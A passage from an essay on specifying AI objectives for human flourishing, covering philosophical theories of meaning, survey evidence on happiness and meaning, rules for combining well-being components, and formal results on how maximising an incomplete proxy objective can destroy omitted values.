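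Some subjectivists accept that result. Others try to avoid it by counting only certain attitudes. Cheshire Calhoun, for example, requires the person to judge that they have good reason to value what they are doing. Sisyphus may not meet this condition, since his desire came from a drug rather than reasoning. But the gods could easily change the drug so that it produced this judgement too.

*Objectivists* about meaning resemble list theorists about well-being. Thaddeus Metz, for example, holds that meaning comes from using one's reason in exceptional ways, especially on matters fundamental to human life, as Einstein did in physics and Nelson Mandela did in politics. Loving the work can add meaning but is not necessary, so a Mother Teresa who found her charity work boring would still have had a somewhat meaningful life. Rolling a stone takes no exceptional use of reason, so on Metz's view the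 drug would not give Sisyphus's life meaning. Taylor himself took an objectivist position in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, arguing that only creative lives are meaningful. On this view, Sisyphus's life would be meaningless even with the drug, because he creates nothing.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2007) argues that meaning requires both love and worth. It arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. A Sisyphus who loves rolling his stone still lacks meaning, because the task is worthless. If, unknown to him, the stone frightened away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village and spread disease, objectivists who look only at consequences would have to say that his life was now quite meaningful, even if he hated every minute of it. Wolf thinks that if he does not care about the villagers, saving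 them makes his life no more meaningful than before.

Wolf also asks whether the drug might leave Sisyphus worse off. She argues that people can enjoy a ripe peach without thinking it important, but to find something fulfilling they have to see it as worthwhile. The drug must therefore have either deluded Sisyphus about stone-rolling or dulled his mind so that he no longer notices how futile it is. Either way, it has damaged him. Wolf allows that someone who has to roll stones forever might still be better off enjoying it.

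If Wolf is right, a machine that made people love worthless tasks would have to impair their judgement, and a well-written objective could penalise it for doing so. But a person whom a machine had altered to love nursing would not be deluded, because nursing is worthwhile. Wolf's account permits this kind of alteration unless she adds a condition about where the love came from. Implanted desires raised the same difficulty for desire and hybrid theories of well-being.

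### What is worth loving

Wolf warns that she has no theory of objective value and no foolproof procedure for identifying what has it. She works from examples of people who love what they do but whose lives still seem to lack something. One solves sudoku puzzles all day, one smokes cannabis, one lives for a pet goldfish, and one copies out *War and Peace* by hand. Their activities tend to be useless or mechanical, and have no value apart from their own interest in them, whereas caring for a disabled partner is valuable regardless of who takes an interest in it.

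These hints are good enough to sort Wolf's examples, but they do not settle how poetry ranks against basketball or how much sudoku a meaningful life can contain. Wolf admits that people are uncomfortable judging other people's lives this way and may not agree. She can leave these questions open because she is not trying to tell anyone what to do, but someone writing an objective needs a complete ranking.

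The worth of an activity also depends on what else is going on in the world. A monk who copied books by hand before printing did something useful, but someone who copies *War and Peace* by hand today does not, even if both make the same movements and love their work equally.

Many philosophers think the order of events in a life also affects its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a life full of good deeds that has less meaning than it might because it repeats endlessly, as in the film *Groundhog Day*. By contrast, a life seems to gain meaning when someone grows through misfortune and later does something good because of it. People who describe their lives this way are usually making the best of events they would never have chosen. A maximiser that counted growth through misfortune as added meaning would have a reason to cause misfortune.

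### Meaning scales

Psychologists mostly avoid these disputes by measuring whether people *feel* that their lives are meaningful. *The Three Meanings of Meaning in Life* (Frank Martela and Michael Steger, 2016) divides this feeling into three parts. *Coherence* is the sense that one's life is understandable, *purpose* is having aims that give it direction, and *significance* is the sense that one's life is worth living. A man serving a life sentence may have coherence without purpose if he understands how he came to be in prison but has no aims.

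In Steger and colleagues' Meaning in Life Questionnaire (2006), people rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Five are about having meaning, such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose", and their ratings add up to a score between 5 and 35. The other five are about looking for meaning. None of the ten is about whether the purpose is a good one. The drugged Sisyphus would score 35 for having meaning and the minimum for looking for it. Baumeister and colleagues mention religious missionaries, political activists and terrorists as people who might have highly meaningful but unhappy lives. A terrorist could get the same score as Sisyphus, though an objectivist would rate the terrorist's life below zero.

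Experimenters can raise people's sense of meaning without giving them anything worthwhile to do. Samantha Heintzelman, Jason Trent and Laura King (2013) showed people photographs of trees in different seasons. Those who saw the photographs in seasonal order rated their lives as more meaningful than those who saw them in random order. In earlier experiments, King and other colleagues (2006) found that putting people in a good mood had a similar effect. These effects are probably brief, but a system that maximised the ratings could use much stronger methods.

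### Does a meaningful life have to be stressful?

If happiness and meaning always rose and fell together, the programmer could measure one and ignore the other. Baumeister and colleagues surveyed 397 adults online three times over a month and let them decide what "happy" and "meaningful" meant. People who reported more of one usually reported more of the other, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.70 in the two surveys that asked about both.

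The researchers then looked for factors that correlated with happiness or meaning but not both. They calculated each factor's correlation with happiness, controlling for meaning, and with meaning, controlling for happiness.

| | Happiness, with meaning held constant | Meaning, with happiness held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling good more of the time | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Being able to buy what one wants | 0.38 | −0.11 |
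| Finding life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Thinking of oneself as a giver | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| Having had more negative events | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Being under more stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |

Health, money and an easy life were linked to happiness but had little to do with meaning. Among parents, time spent on childcare was associated with more meaning (0.21) but had no clear link to happiness. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that people have children despite the worry and lost sleep because they want meaning as well as happiness.

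The figures for stress and negative events are easy to misread. Baumeister and colleagues write that people with very meaningful lives have more stress than other people, but this is true only when comparing people who are equally happy. Their figures imply an ordinary correlation between stress and meaning of about −0.17, so more stressed people rated their lives as slightly less meaningful. (As a check, the same calculation for helping people in need gives correlations of about 0.25 with meaning and 0.11 with happiness, very close to the reported 0.24 and 0.11.) The positive figure in the table may arise because someone who is under a lot of stress but as happy as a relaxed neighbour must have something to compensate, and a sense of meaning is a likely candidate.

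The study suggests that the two scores reflect different things, but it does not show that a planner would make people's lives more meaningful by making them harder. The researchers call the results tentative because they tested so many correlations that some would look impressive by chance. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that the findings may apply only to North America.

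### Richer and poorer countries

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014), Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries using Gallup's survey of more than 140,000 people. People in poorer countries were more likely to answer yes when asked whether their lives had "an important purpose or meaning", but life satisfaction was much higher in richer countries. Countries where fewer people reported a purpose also had higher suicide rates, whereas life satisfaction did not predict suicide.

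People in poorer countries were more religious, which seems to explain part of their greater sense of meaning, even after Oishi and Diener controlled for education, birth rates and individualism. But about nine in ten people worldwide said yes, so the question has the same weakness as Gallup's yes-or-no questions about happiness. "Purpose" may also mean something different to a devout farmer in Togo than to an accountant in Paris.

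The Global Flourishing Study avoids the yes-or-no problem by using a scale from 0 to 10 to ask how far people feel that what they do is worthwhile and that they understand their purpose in life. Its researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years, and Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues (2025) reported the first results, from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. The study scores meaning separately from happiness, and Ruan and colleagues keep the same distinction in their proposal for judging AI. Again, several richer countries did well on life evaluation and financial security but less well on meaning. VanderWeele and colleagues ask whether countries can develop economically without losing meaning, but the first round of the survey cannot show that development causes the loss, because it compares different countries at one time. People in some countries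 may also be readier to choose high numbers.

A planner who wanted to maximise happiness would use this evidence to justify making people healthier, richer and less worried. According to Baumeister and colleagues' figures, this would do little harm to meaning as long as people still had others to look after. A planner who wanted to maximise reported meaning would have much less reason to reduce illness or poverty. This planner might do better to promote religion, encourage people to have children and recruit them to causes, even if the causes made them miserable. Because happiness and meaning usually go together, the two planners might agree for a long time before their policies had different results. The first might eventually leave people contented but with nothing to do, while the second might leave them exhausted and fanatical.

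### When nothing needs doing

Either planner might also be powerful enough to solve the problems that give people worthwhile things to do. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do practically everything and people govern themselves well. Machines do all the paid work, so people have time to keep fit, raise children and learn things. But a drug could keep them as fit as exercise would, and a machine might raise a child better than they could. Bostrom calls this *deep redundancy*, because people's efforts are unnecessary even in their leisure.

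Wolf's own examples of acting from love would be very different in a solved world. She visits her brother in hospital, helps a friend carry a sofa downstairs, and stays up all night making her daughter a butterfly costume. In a solved world her brother would not be ill, machines would move the sofa, and a machine could make a better costume in seconds. She could still sew, but she might begin to look like the person copying out *War and Peace*.

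Taylor makes a related point about birds that migrate across the globe every year. A cage with plenty of food and protection would save them the journey, but he thinks it would be "their condemnation", because what matters to them is the flying, not what they hope to gain by it.

Achievement seems to need obstacles as well. Gwen Bradford (2015) argues in *Achievement* that to achieve something, a person must bring it about competently through a difficult process, meaning one that takes a great deal of effort. If a machine made everything effortless, people would have the results but no achievements. However, Bradford does not require the result to be useful. Climbing a mountain is an achievement even if there is nothing at the top or the climber could have taken a helicopter. On her account, people in a solved world could still achieve things by setting themselves difficult tasks.

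In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and argued that in a utopia where nobody needed anything, games would be all that was left to do. It is encouraging that millions of people have gone on playing, studying and caring about chess since a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, even though a machine could choose better moves for them. But Suits ended his book worrying that his utopians might come to feel that a life of games was not worth living, and persuade themselves that their carpentry and science were necessary after all.

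The worry is reasonable if meaning requires a contribution to something other than oneself. Chess players today usually have other things that matter, such as jobs and children who depend on them, so their enjoyment of the game does not show that a life of only games could be meaningful.

Bostrom thinks people in a solved world could still have intense pleasure, rich experiences, and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial purposes, as people do when they play games. They could also have purposes that come from other people, which are harder for a machine to take over. If a girl wants a costume that her mother made, only her mother can supply it. The same goes for keeping a promise in person, or for a ceremony that counts only if the community performs it.

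Relationships like these would satisfy Wolf's definition, since a daughter is worth loving whether or not she needs anything. They also satisfy Taylor's, which requires only that people have something to do and the will to do it. They may not satisfy Metz's, which reserves great meaning for exceptional uses of reason. In a solved world, nobody could make a major discovery in physics, as Einstein did, or end an unjust regime, as Mandela did.

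A system that maximised meaning, and took it to require real contributions, would have a reason to leave some diseases uncured so that doctors had something worthwhile to do. Few people would accept that, just as few would want to keep apartheid so that someone could fight it as Mandela did. If the system instead maximised the *feeling* of contributing, it could cure every disease and give doctors patients who were only pretending to be ill.

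## Combining the components into one score

Suppose the programmer has good definitions of happiness, love and meaning, and can score each from 0 to 10. The system still needs a rule for trading them off, because many choices give people more of one and less of another. A job in another city might make someone's life more meaningful but leave less time for their marriage.

A person's life could follow one of three plans. Plan A makes them extremely happy but gives them little love or meaning. Plan B gives them moderate amounts of happiness, love and meaning, and plan C gives them a slightly smaller total, split equally among the three components.

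| Plan | Happiness | Love | Meaning | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 100 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 91.1 | 4.5 |

Plan A ranks first if the scores for happiness, love and meaning are added, plan B if they are multiplied, and plan C if each plan is judged by its lowest score. The results can differ only because no plan scores highest on all three. A has the most happiness, B the most love and C the most meaning, so better measurements would not settle the choice.

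### What each rule would do

A system that adds the scores will put its resources into whichever component gains the most points per unit of resources. If brain stimulation makes that component happiness, the system will work only on happiness until that score reaches its maximum, and only then turn to love and meaning. If the score has no maximum, the system will behave like a hedonistic maximiser.

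Multiplying the component scores favours balance. Raising love from 2 to 3 increases plan A's score by half, whereas raising happiness from 9 to 10 would increase a score by only a ninth. But a zero for any component makes the whole score zero. A scientist who lives alone and loves nobody would score zero, however happy she was and however important her work, and the system could not raise her score by helping with her research unless it also found her someone to love.

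Judging a plan by its lowest score protects whatever the person has least of, no matter how much of the other components they must give up. Someone following plan C could not trade a hundredth of a point of love for perfect happiness and a deeply meaningful career.

Another option is to set a floor for each component, reject any plan that falls below one, and pick the remaining plan with the highest total score. With every floor at 3, this rule rejects A and picks B. With every floor at 2 it picks A, and at 4.2 only C is left. Floors prevent the worst neglect, but a maximiser may raise some components only as far as their floors. If the floors are at 3 and happiness takes the fewest resources per point, it will provide exactly 3 points of love and 3 of meaning, and put everything else into happiness.

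The results also depend on how the programmer numbers the scales. If love is scored out of 20 instead of 10, every love score doubles and B has the higher total instead of A. Doubling a scale doesn't change which option has the higher product, because it doubles every product, but adding a constant to the scores can. Adding 20 to every score in the table makes A's product (15,180) higher than B's (15,000). Multiplying therefore makes sense only if zero means having none of the thing, and psychologists' scales don't work that way. On Steger's questionnaire, for example, the lowest possible score for having meaning is 5.

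### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to explain how a future that sounds wonderful could still lose most of its possible value. A world of happy, free people who are all clones might fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. They compare this world to a person for whom everything is going right except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person is one problem away from an excellent life, but their overall well-being may be closer to average.

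In a simple version of their model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. Half of all futures score less than 0.01. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores about 0.034, and one that just reaches the top thousandth scores about 0.48.

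Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a toy model, and its numbers are sensitive to its assumptions. With ten factors instead of five, the expected product falls to 0.001, so dividing "love" into friendship, romance and family makes the future look worse. The factors also may not be independent, since happiness and meaning usually go together. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be about 0.17.

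A less obvious assumption is that value equals the product rather than, for example, its fifth root (the *geometric mean*). Both put futures in the same order, since a higher product always has a higher root, but the average geometric mean is about 0.40. The choice also affects which gambles are worth taking. If all five factors are 0.5 and value is the product, we should give up that future for a 4% chance of a perfect one and a 96% chance of extinction. If value is the geometric mean, we should refuse unless the chance of perfection is above 50%. Because Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, the figure of 0.03 depends on a very bold attitude to risk.

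The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. No factor can fall below 0, so a universe full of tormented animals or digital minds scores at least as high as an empty one. A system that maximised this score would have no reason to prefer extinction to endless torture. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negatives multiply to make a positive. A life that scored −2 for happiness, −3 for love and 4 for meaning would get 24, and making the person more miserable would raise the score. Moorhouse and MacAskill do consider bad outcomes elsewhere in the essay, where they argue that if goods and bads count separately, and there is a limit to how much either can count, spending even a very small share of resources on bad things could remove most of the future's value.

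### Goods that are on a par

All these rules assume that, of any two lives, either one is better or they are exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that sometimes neither is true. Suppose someone is deciding whether to have children or devote themselves to a career, and judges that neither life would be better. If the two lives were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the career the better choice. But for many people it would not settle the matter, so the lives cannot be equal.

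They may still be comparable. Each is better in some ways, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. Chang describes such options as *on a par* and calls choices between them *hard choices*.

If she is right, no single score can rank every life, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. If the programmer gives the two lives the same score, the higher salary puts the career ahead, and if the scores differ, one life was ahead from the start.

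Some philosophers think that one of the lives is better and we can't tell which. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the student would still find the choice hard even if he knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how unhappy his mother would be without him. This shows that knowing the consequences would not be enough to make the choice easy, but the student may still not know how much each consequence matters.

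Chang proposes that designers build machines that recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. She thinks it is permissible to flip a coin when options are uncertain or impossible to compare, but that being on a par never in itself justifies a coin flip. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a talk in which Chang said that people respond to hard choices by committing or drifting. If Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par and you commit to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with. If you drift into living with Harry, he remains on a par with the others. A machine might predict that you would commit to Harry, but the prediction would not make him the best choice, because you would not yet have committed to anyone.

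In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says this redesign would be expensive but is necessary. She leads a project to develop it. The project has a British government-funded grant for AI safety research, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

One reply is that a system that has to act will rank its options anyway. Wang explains that a self-driving car gives each possible path a single score by weighing safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers adjust the weights until the car drives well in tests, and nobody claims that the result is a considered ethical judgement. A car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous and of little use.

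This reply shows that designers can't always leave hard choices to people, but it does not show that every option has a true rank. Someone who can't decide between cereal and a doughnut for breakfast can eat one without thinking it better. For a single breakfast, the difference between picking an option and judging it better hardly matters. But suppose a system arranges the lives of a billion people, and its weights slightly favour careers over children. People for whom the two are on a par would make different choices if left to themselves, but the system would choose careers for all of them.

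Wang suggests a way to detect hard choices while still using scores. The system would use several sets of weights instead of one, covering the range that reasonable people might accept, and would prefer one option to another only if it scored higher under every set. In the example above, plan A beats plan B by 15 to 14 with equal weights, but B beats A by 19 to 17 if love counts twice, so the system would treat the choice as hard. Raising B's meaning score from 4 to 4.5 would not change that, just as a slightly higher salary does not settle the choice between children and a career.

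A list of every plan that no other plan beats on all counts would not show which of them to choose. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on the list, because the cake is better for anyone who wants cake. Several sets of weights would all rank preventing the Holocaust higher. But somebody must still decide which weights are reasonable, and Wang has not tested whether the method works in practice.

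A language model can describe a decision as hard and leave it to the user, which complicates Chang's claim that current AI has no room for hard choices. Wang doubts that this counts, because the model is predicting text rather than weighing options of its own. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants advice about whether to have children. It would matter more if the system had to act on its own for years, because a model that can describe a choice as hard may still choose by applying a fixed set of weights.

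### Indices of flourishing

Researchers who measure well-being have had to choose components and weights. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposed five domains of a flourishing life: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. He chose them because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. He added a sixth, financial and material stability, because it helps people keep the other five. The Global Flourishing Study uses the same domains.

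The list is wider than happiness, love and meaning, and the reasons for it are sensible for a survey. But even when people agree that they want something, we still don't know how much of it they would give up for something else. For example, almost everyone wants both health and close relationships, but people disagree about whether to move away from their friends for better medical care.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turns these domains into a test for language models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It has 1,229 questions, over three-quarters of them with set answers. Many come from existing exams, so a model earns marks for health by knowing anatomy and for meaning by knowing academic philosophy. The remaining questions ask for advice, and other language models acting as experts mark the answers. An answer about retirement savings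 can also earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family.

The benchmark uses the geometric mean so that a strong result in one dimension cannot hide a weak one in another. The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of three marks: one for the set questions, one for advice in that dimension, and one for relevant advice given in answer to other dimensions' questions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the dimension scores. The marking of advice also includes something like a floor. An answer can earn at most 32.5 points before conversion to a percentage, but it loses 100 for promoting harmful behaviour, so good advice cannot make up for it.

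None of the 28 models reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is "somewhat arbitrary". OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72. It scored 88 for finances and 87 for character, but only 43 for faith and spirituality, a seventh dimension that Hilliard and colleagues had added to VanderWeele's six. Without faith, o3 would have scored 78. With an ordinary average of all seven dimensions, it would have scored 73. Including faith therefore changed o3's score more than multiplying the dimension scores instead of adding them.

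The reasons for including faith therefore matter. VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, along with family, work and education, but not as a component of it. Gloo, the technology company that directed the research, worked with the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture and had found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more. That finding supports VanderWeele's view at least as well, since something that helps people flourish need not be part of flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues argue more convincingly that for many religious people communion with God is part of what a good life means, though an atheist could reasonably refuse to give faith a seventh of the score.

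A later study from the same line of work, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), judges AI by an openly Christian standard. This makes its choice of values easier to see, but people who don't share those values may still reject it.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark also measures what models know and advise, not what happens to people who take the advice. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) comes somewhat closer by having a simulated user talk with each model, but it can't measure whether the model improves a real person's life this way.

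Ruan and colleagues propose measuring the effects on people. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, multiply each by a weight, and add up the results. The weights sum to 1 and are meant to represent society's priorities, but nobody has yet worked out what they should be. *Return on Flourishing* is the increase in this total divided by the cost of achieving it. Maximising this ratio could favour small, cheap projects over larger ones that do far more good. For example, a scheme that costs 1 and adds 2 units of flourishing has a higher return than one that costs 100 and adds 150.

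Ruan and colleagues say the combined score is not a ready-made reward function and should not be maximised alone. They say an AI project should normally go ahead only if it also passes several other tests. No important dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, no group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the project must do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. The result must also hold under different weights, much as Wang's system requires different sets of weights to agree. In their hypothetical example, a company uses AI to raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. The company would have to redesign the project, however large its profits.

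These safeguards fit awkwardly with another part of the proposal. Ruan and colleagues also suggest putting flourishing directly into AI systems' objectives, alongside profit or efficiency, and giving it more weight as goods become abundant. A company reviewing a project can stop to ask whether a weight was a mistake, but a maximiser would keep trading one good for another at the rate it was given. The theorem on wrong trade-off rates in the next section shows how bad the results can be.

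### Who sets the weights

Engineers often set weights by trial and error. According to Cheng, Chang described designers who assign weights, look at a sample of the results, and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. This relies on people's judgement of familiar cases, so it gives little assurance about cases unlike those in the sample. Hilliard and colleagues weight all seven dimensions equally, which is also a choice. If they had split relationships into friendship and family, relationships would have counted twice.

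Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set the weights and minimum levels, within ethical and legal limits, so that the company deploying the system does not decide alone. This is fairer, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. People who rank love above meaning may have no reason to change their minds when they meet people who rank them the other way.

Researchers can at least separate the calculations from the choice of values. Wang describes a study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated organs across the United States. Sending organs further helps the sickest patients in every region, but it takes longer and costs more. Bertsimas's team identified policies that could not be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and left the choice between them to policymakers. The system could likewise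 let people choose between plans A, B and C instead of picking the one with the highest score.

### Combining across people

A system that affects many people also has to combine their lives into a score for the world, and no rule for doing this fits everything that most people find obvious. Suppose a million people have excellent lives, at 10 points each. Raising them all to 11 and adding 999 million people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 each, seems better, since everyone who already existed gains and the new people have lives worth having. Sharing well-being equally, so that all one billion people have 0.12, then seems better still, because it is fairer and the total rises from 110.9 million points to 120 million. Together, these steps imply that a billion lives barely worth living are better than a million excellent ones, which Derek Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*.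 The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proved in 1989 that principles like the ones behind these steps cannot all be true unless the Repugnant Conclusion is too, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later proved similar *impossibility theorems* from weaker assumptions. Adding up everyone's well-being means accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging avoids it, but implies that adding happy people can make the world worse if they are less happy than everyone else. *Critical-level* views count a new life as an improvement only if it is well above the point at which life becomes worth living, so they imply that adding some lives worth living makes the world worse. A few philosophers instead deny that if one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must be better than the third. A maximiser could not adopt that solution, because its scores always put worlds in a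 consistent order.

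## What maximising does to a definition that is almost right

Nobody should expect to get every definition and weight in an objective exactly right. Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that small mistakes can lead to the loss of nearly everything of value. If they caused only small losses, a system that maximised a good approximation would produce something close to the best outcome. Computer scientists and philosophers have since built mathematical models to find out when small mistakes lead to such large losses.

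### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky's main example is an objective that includes every human value except the dislike of repetition. A system with this objective would search for the best possible experience until further searching stopped being worthwhile. It would then have no reason to produce anything else, so it would fill the universe with minds repeating that one experience. The experience might be well worth having once, but Yudkowsky thinks a universe of nothing else would be almost worthless.

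Adding boredom to the objective is hard because the programmer would have to specify which kinds of variety matter. People don't get bored of breathing, although they do it all their lives, and a list of random digits is boring even if no sequence in it repeats.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument and repeats two more of Yudkowsky's examples. If the objective leaves out contact with reality, the system may put everyone in experience machines. If it leaves out consciousness, the system may build a civilisation that seems to flourish but in which nobody feels anything.

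The argument can be set out like this:

1. Human values have several parts, and the loss of certain single parts would leave the future almost worthless.
2. A powerful maximiser will preserve one of these parts only if its objective gives it a reason to.
3. An objective that does not take over human values in reliable detail will almost certainly lack at least one of these parts.
4. A future shaped by such an objective will therefore contain almost nothing of worth.

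The first premise is an ethical one, that the parts of value multiply together. If they add up instead, a universe of endlessly repeated joy loses the value of variety but keeps the value of joy, and a hedonist would say it loses nothing. Yudkowsky claims only that more than one part is essential, not that every part is.

Yudkowsky also makes a broader claim that covers many kinds of small error, not just the removal of a whole ingredient. Suppose an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes up 1,000 bytes of computer memory. If someone changes the description slightly and a powerful system maximises the altered version, he expects the value of the outcome to fall off rapidly.

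The closest Carlsmith comes to an argument for this claim is a statistical one. Two objectives may match on ordinary lives but differ across the far larger set of states that a powerful system could bring about. If they are unrelated in that larger set, we should expect the state that scores highest on the wrong objective to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing. Carlsmith does not think this argument is conclusive, because it does not explain when or why the two objectives would diverge. They may also not diverge completely. If an objective is about conscious minds enjoying themselves, its highest-scoring state at least contains conscious minds, which a random arrangement of matter would not.

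### Why omitted goods disappear

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives one explanation, competition for resources. In its model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, each measuring an attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better if the others stay the same, but raising any attribute uses limited resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. True value depends on all the attributes, but the objective that people give the system depends on only some of them.

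Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a state that maximises its objective, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. If one were higher, the system could reduce it slightly without lowering its score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise its score, so the original state could not have been a maximum.

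They apply the model to a website that ranks posts for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the scores for these four things, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The best ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. But the well-being of a community is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

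If no score can fall below zero, the system will end with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for both diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.1. If the site had started with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, its total would have fallen from 18 to 14.1, even though both of the designers' measures had risen.

The theorem also applies to an objective that counts only something associated with what people want, such as smiling. If keeping people happy uses resources that could produce more smiles, a system that maximises smiling will reduce happiness to its lowest level.

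The proof relies on each attribute requiring resources of its own. In ordinary life happiness and love often reinforce each other, so a weak system that maximised happiness might also promote love, just as the weak system in Yudkowsky's earlier example promoted freedom. The model fits better once a system can produce happiness directly, because promoting love then takes resources that the system could use to produce more happiness.

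Losing the omitted attributes is not always bad. Suppose a point of happiness and a point of beauty take the same resources to produce, but the point of beauty is worth twice as much. A system that maximises only beauty would put all its resources into beauty, which is also the best use of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls their condition *Compactness*. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states at least that good that the available resources allow is closed and bounded. This set ignores any limits on how low the attributes can go. Closed and bounded roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads out of the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete objective can make the world as bad as you like, provided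 that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth tests this condition on a world with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, so each extra point of either attribute uses twice as many resources as the point before. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64.

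Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the objective counts only happiness. The world starts with 3 points of each, and the system gives up beauty only when it has to.

| | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One point of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two points gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

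True value rises at first, because the system has spare resources and can add happiness without reducing beauty. Anyone checking its work at this stage would be pleased. After that, the system has to give up some beauty for each gain in happiness, and it has to give up more each time. Giving up the last point of beauty adds less than 0.08 points of happiness, but the system does it anyway because its objective gives beauty no weight.

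The world ends up worse than it began, with a true value of 4.25 instead of 6. But if it had started with 2 points of each, for a true value of 4, the same final state would have been a slight improvement.

Neth suggests measuring the loss in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best possible state and the final one, which is about 2.4 here wherever the world starts. If working out how to measure beauty would lose more value than this, it would be better to accept maximising happiness. *Actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the final one. It is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 points of each, and −0.25 if it starts with 2.

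When the world starts with 2 points each of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness improves it, even though the example still satisfies Compactness. Neth concludes that Compactness is too weak to explain when maximising a proxy does harm. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, with negative numbers standing for ugliness, the system would lower it that far to gain an extra 0.07 points of happiness. Happiness would rise to 4.32, and true value would fall to −5.68.

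Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we rescale true value to run from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states. Equal amounts of happiness and beauty are still best, and a system that maximises happiness still gives up all the beauty. But Compactness no longer holds, because no state can score below 0.

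### A balanced world

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one omitted attribute above its lowest level. A maximiser that settles on a final state drives all the omitted attributes to their lowest levels, so under this condition it cannot end in any of the best states.

*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the present instead. It holds if, for some omitted attribute, every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present. Maximising the objective will then eventually leave the world worse off than doing nothing would. Both versions of the happiness and beauty example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one that starts with 3 points of each satisfies Actual Balance.

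If a university department maximises the number of papers it publishes, it might benefit at first from publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. But if the papers became as insignificant as papers can be, no number of them would make up for it, and the department would be worse off than before it started maximising.

Actual Balance requires only an order of value, not an exact scale, and Neth notes that the order can be incomplete. It could therefore hold even if Chang is right that some lives are on a par, as long as the present is clearly better than any world that has lost the omitted good.

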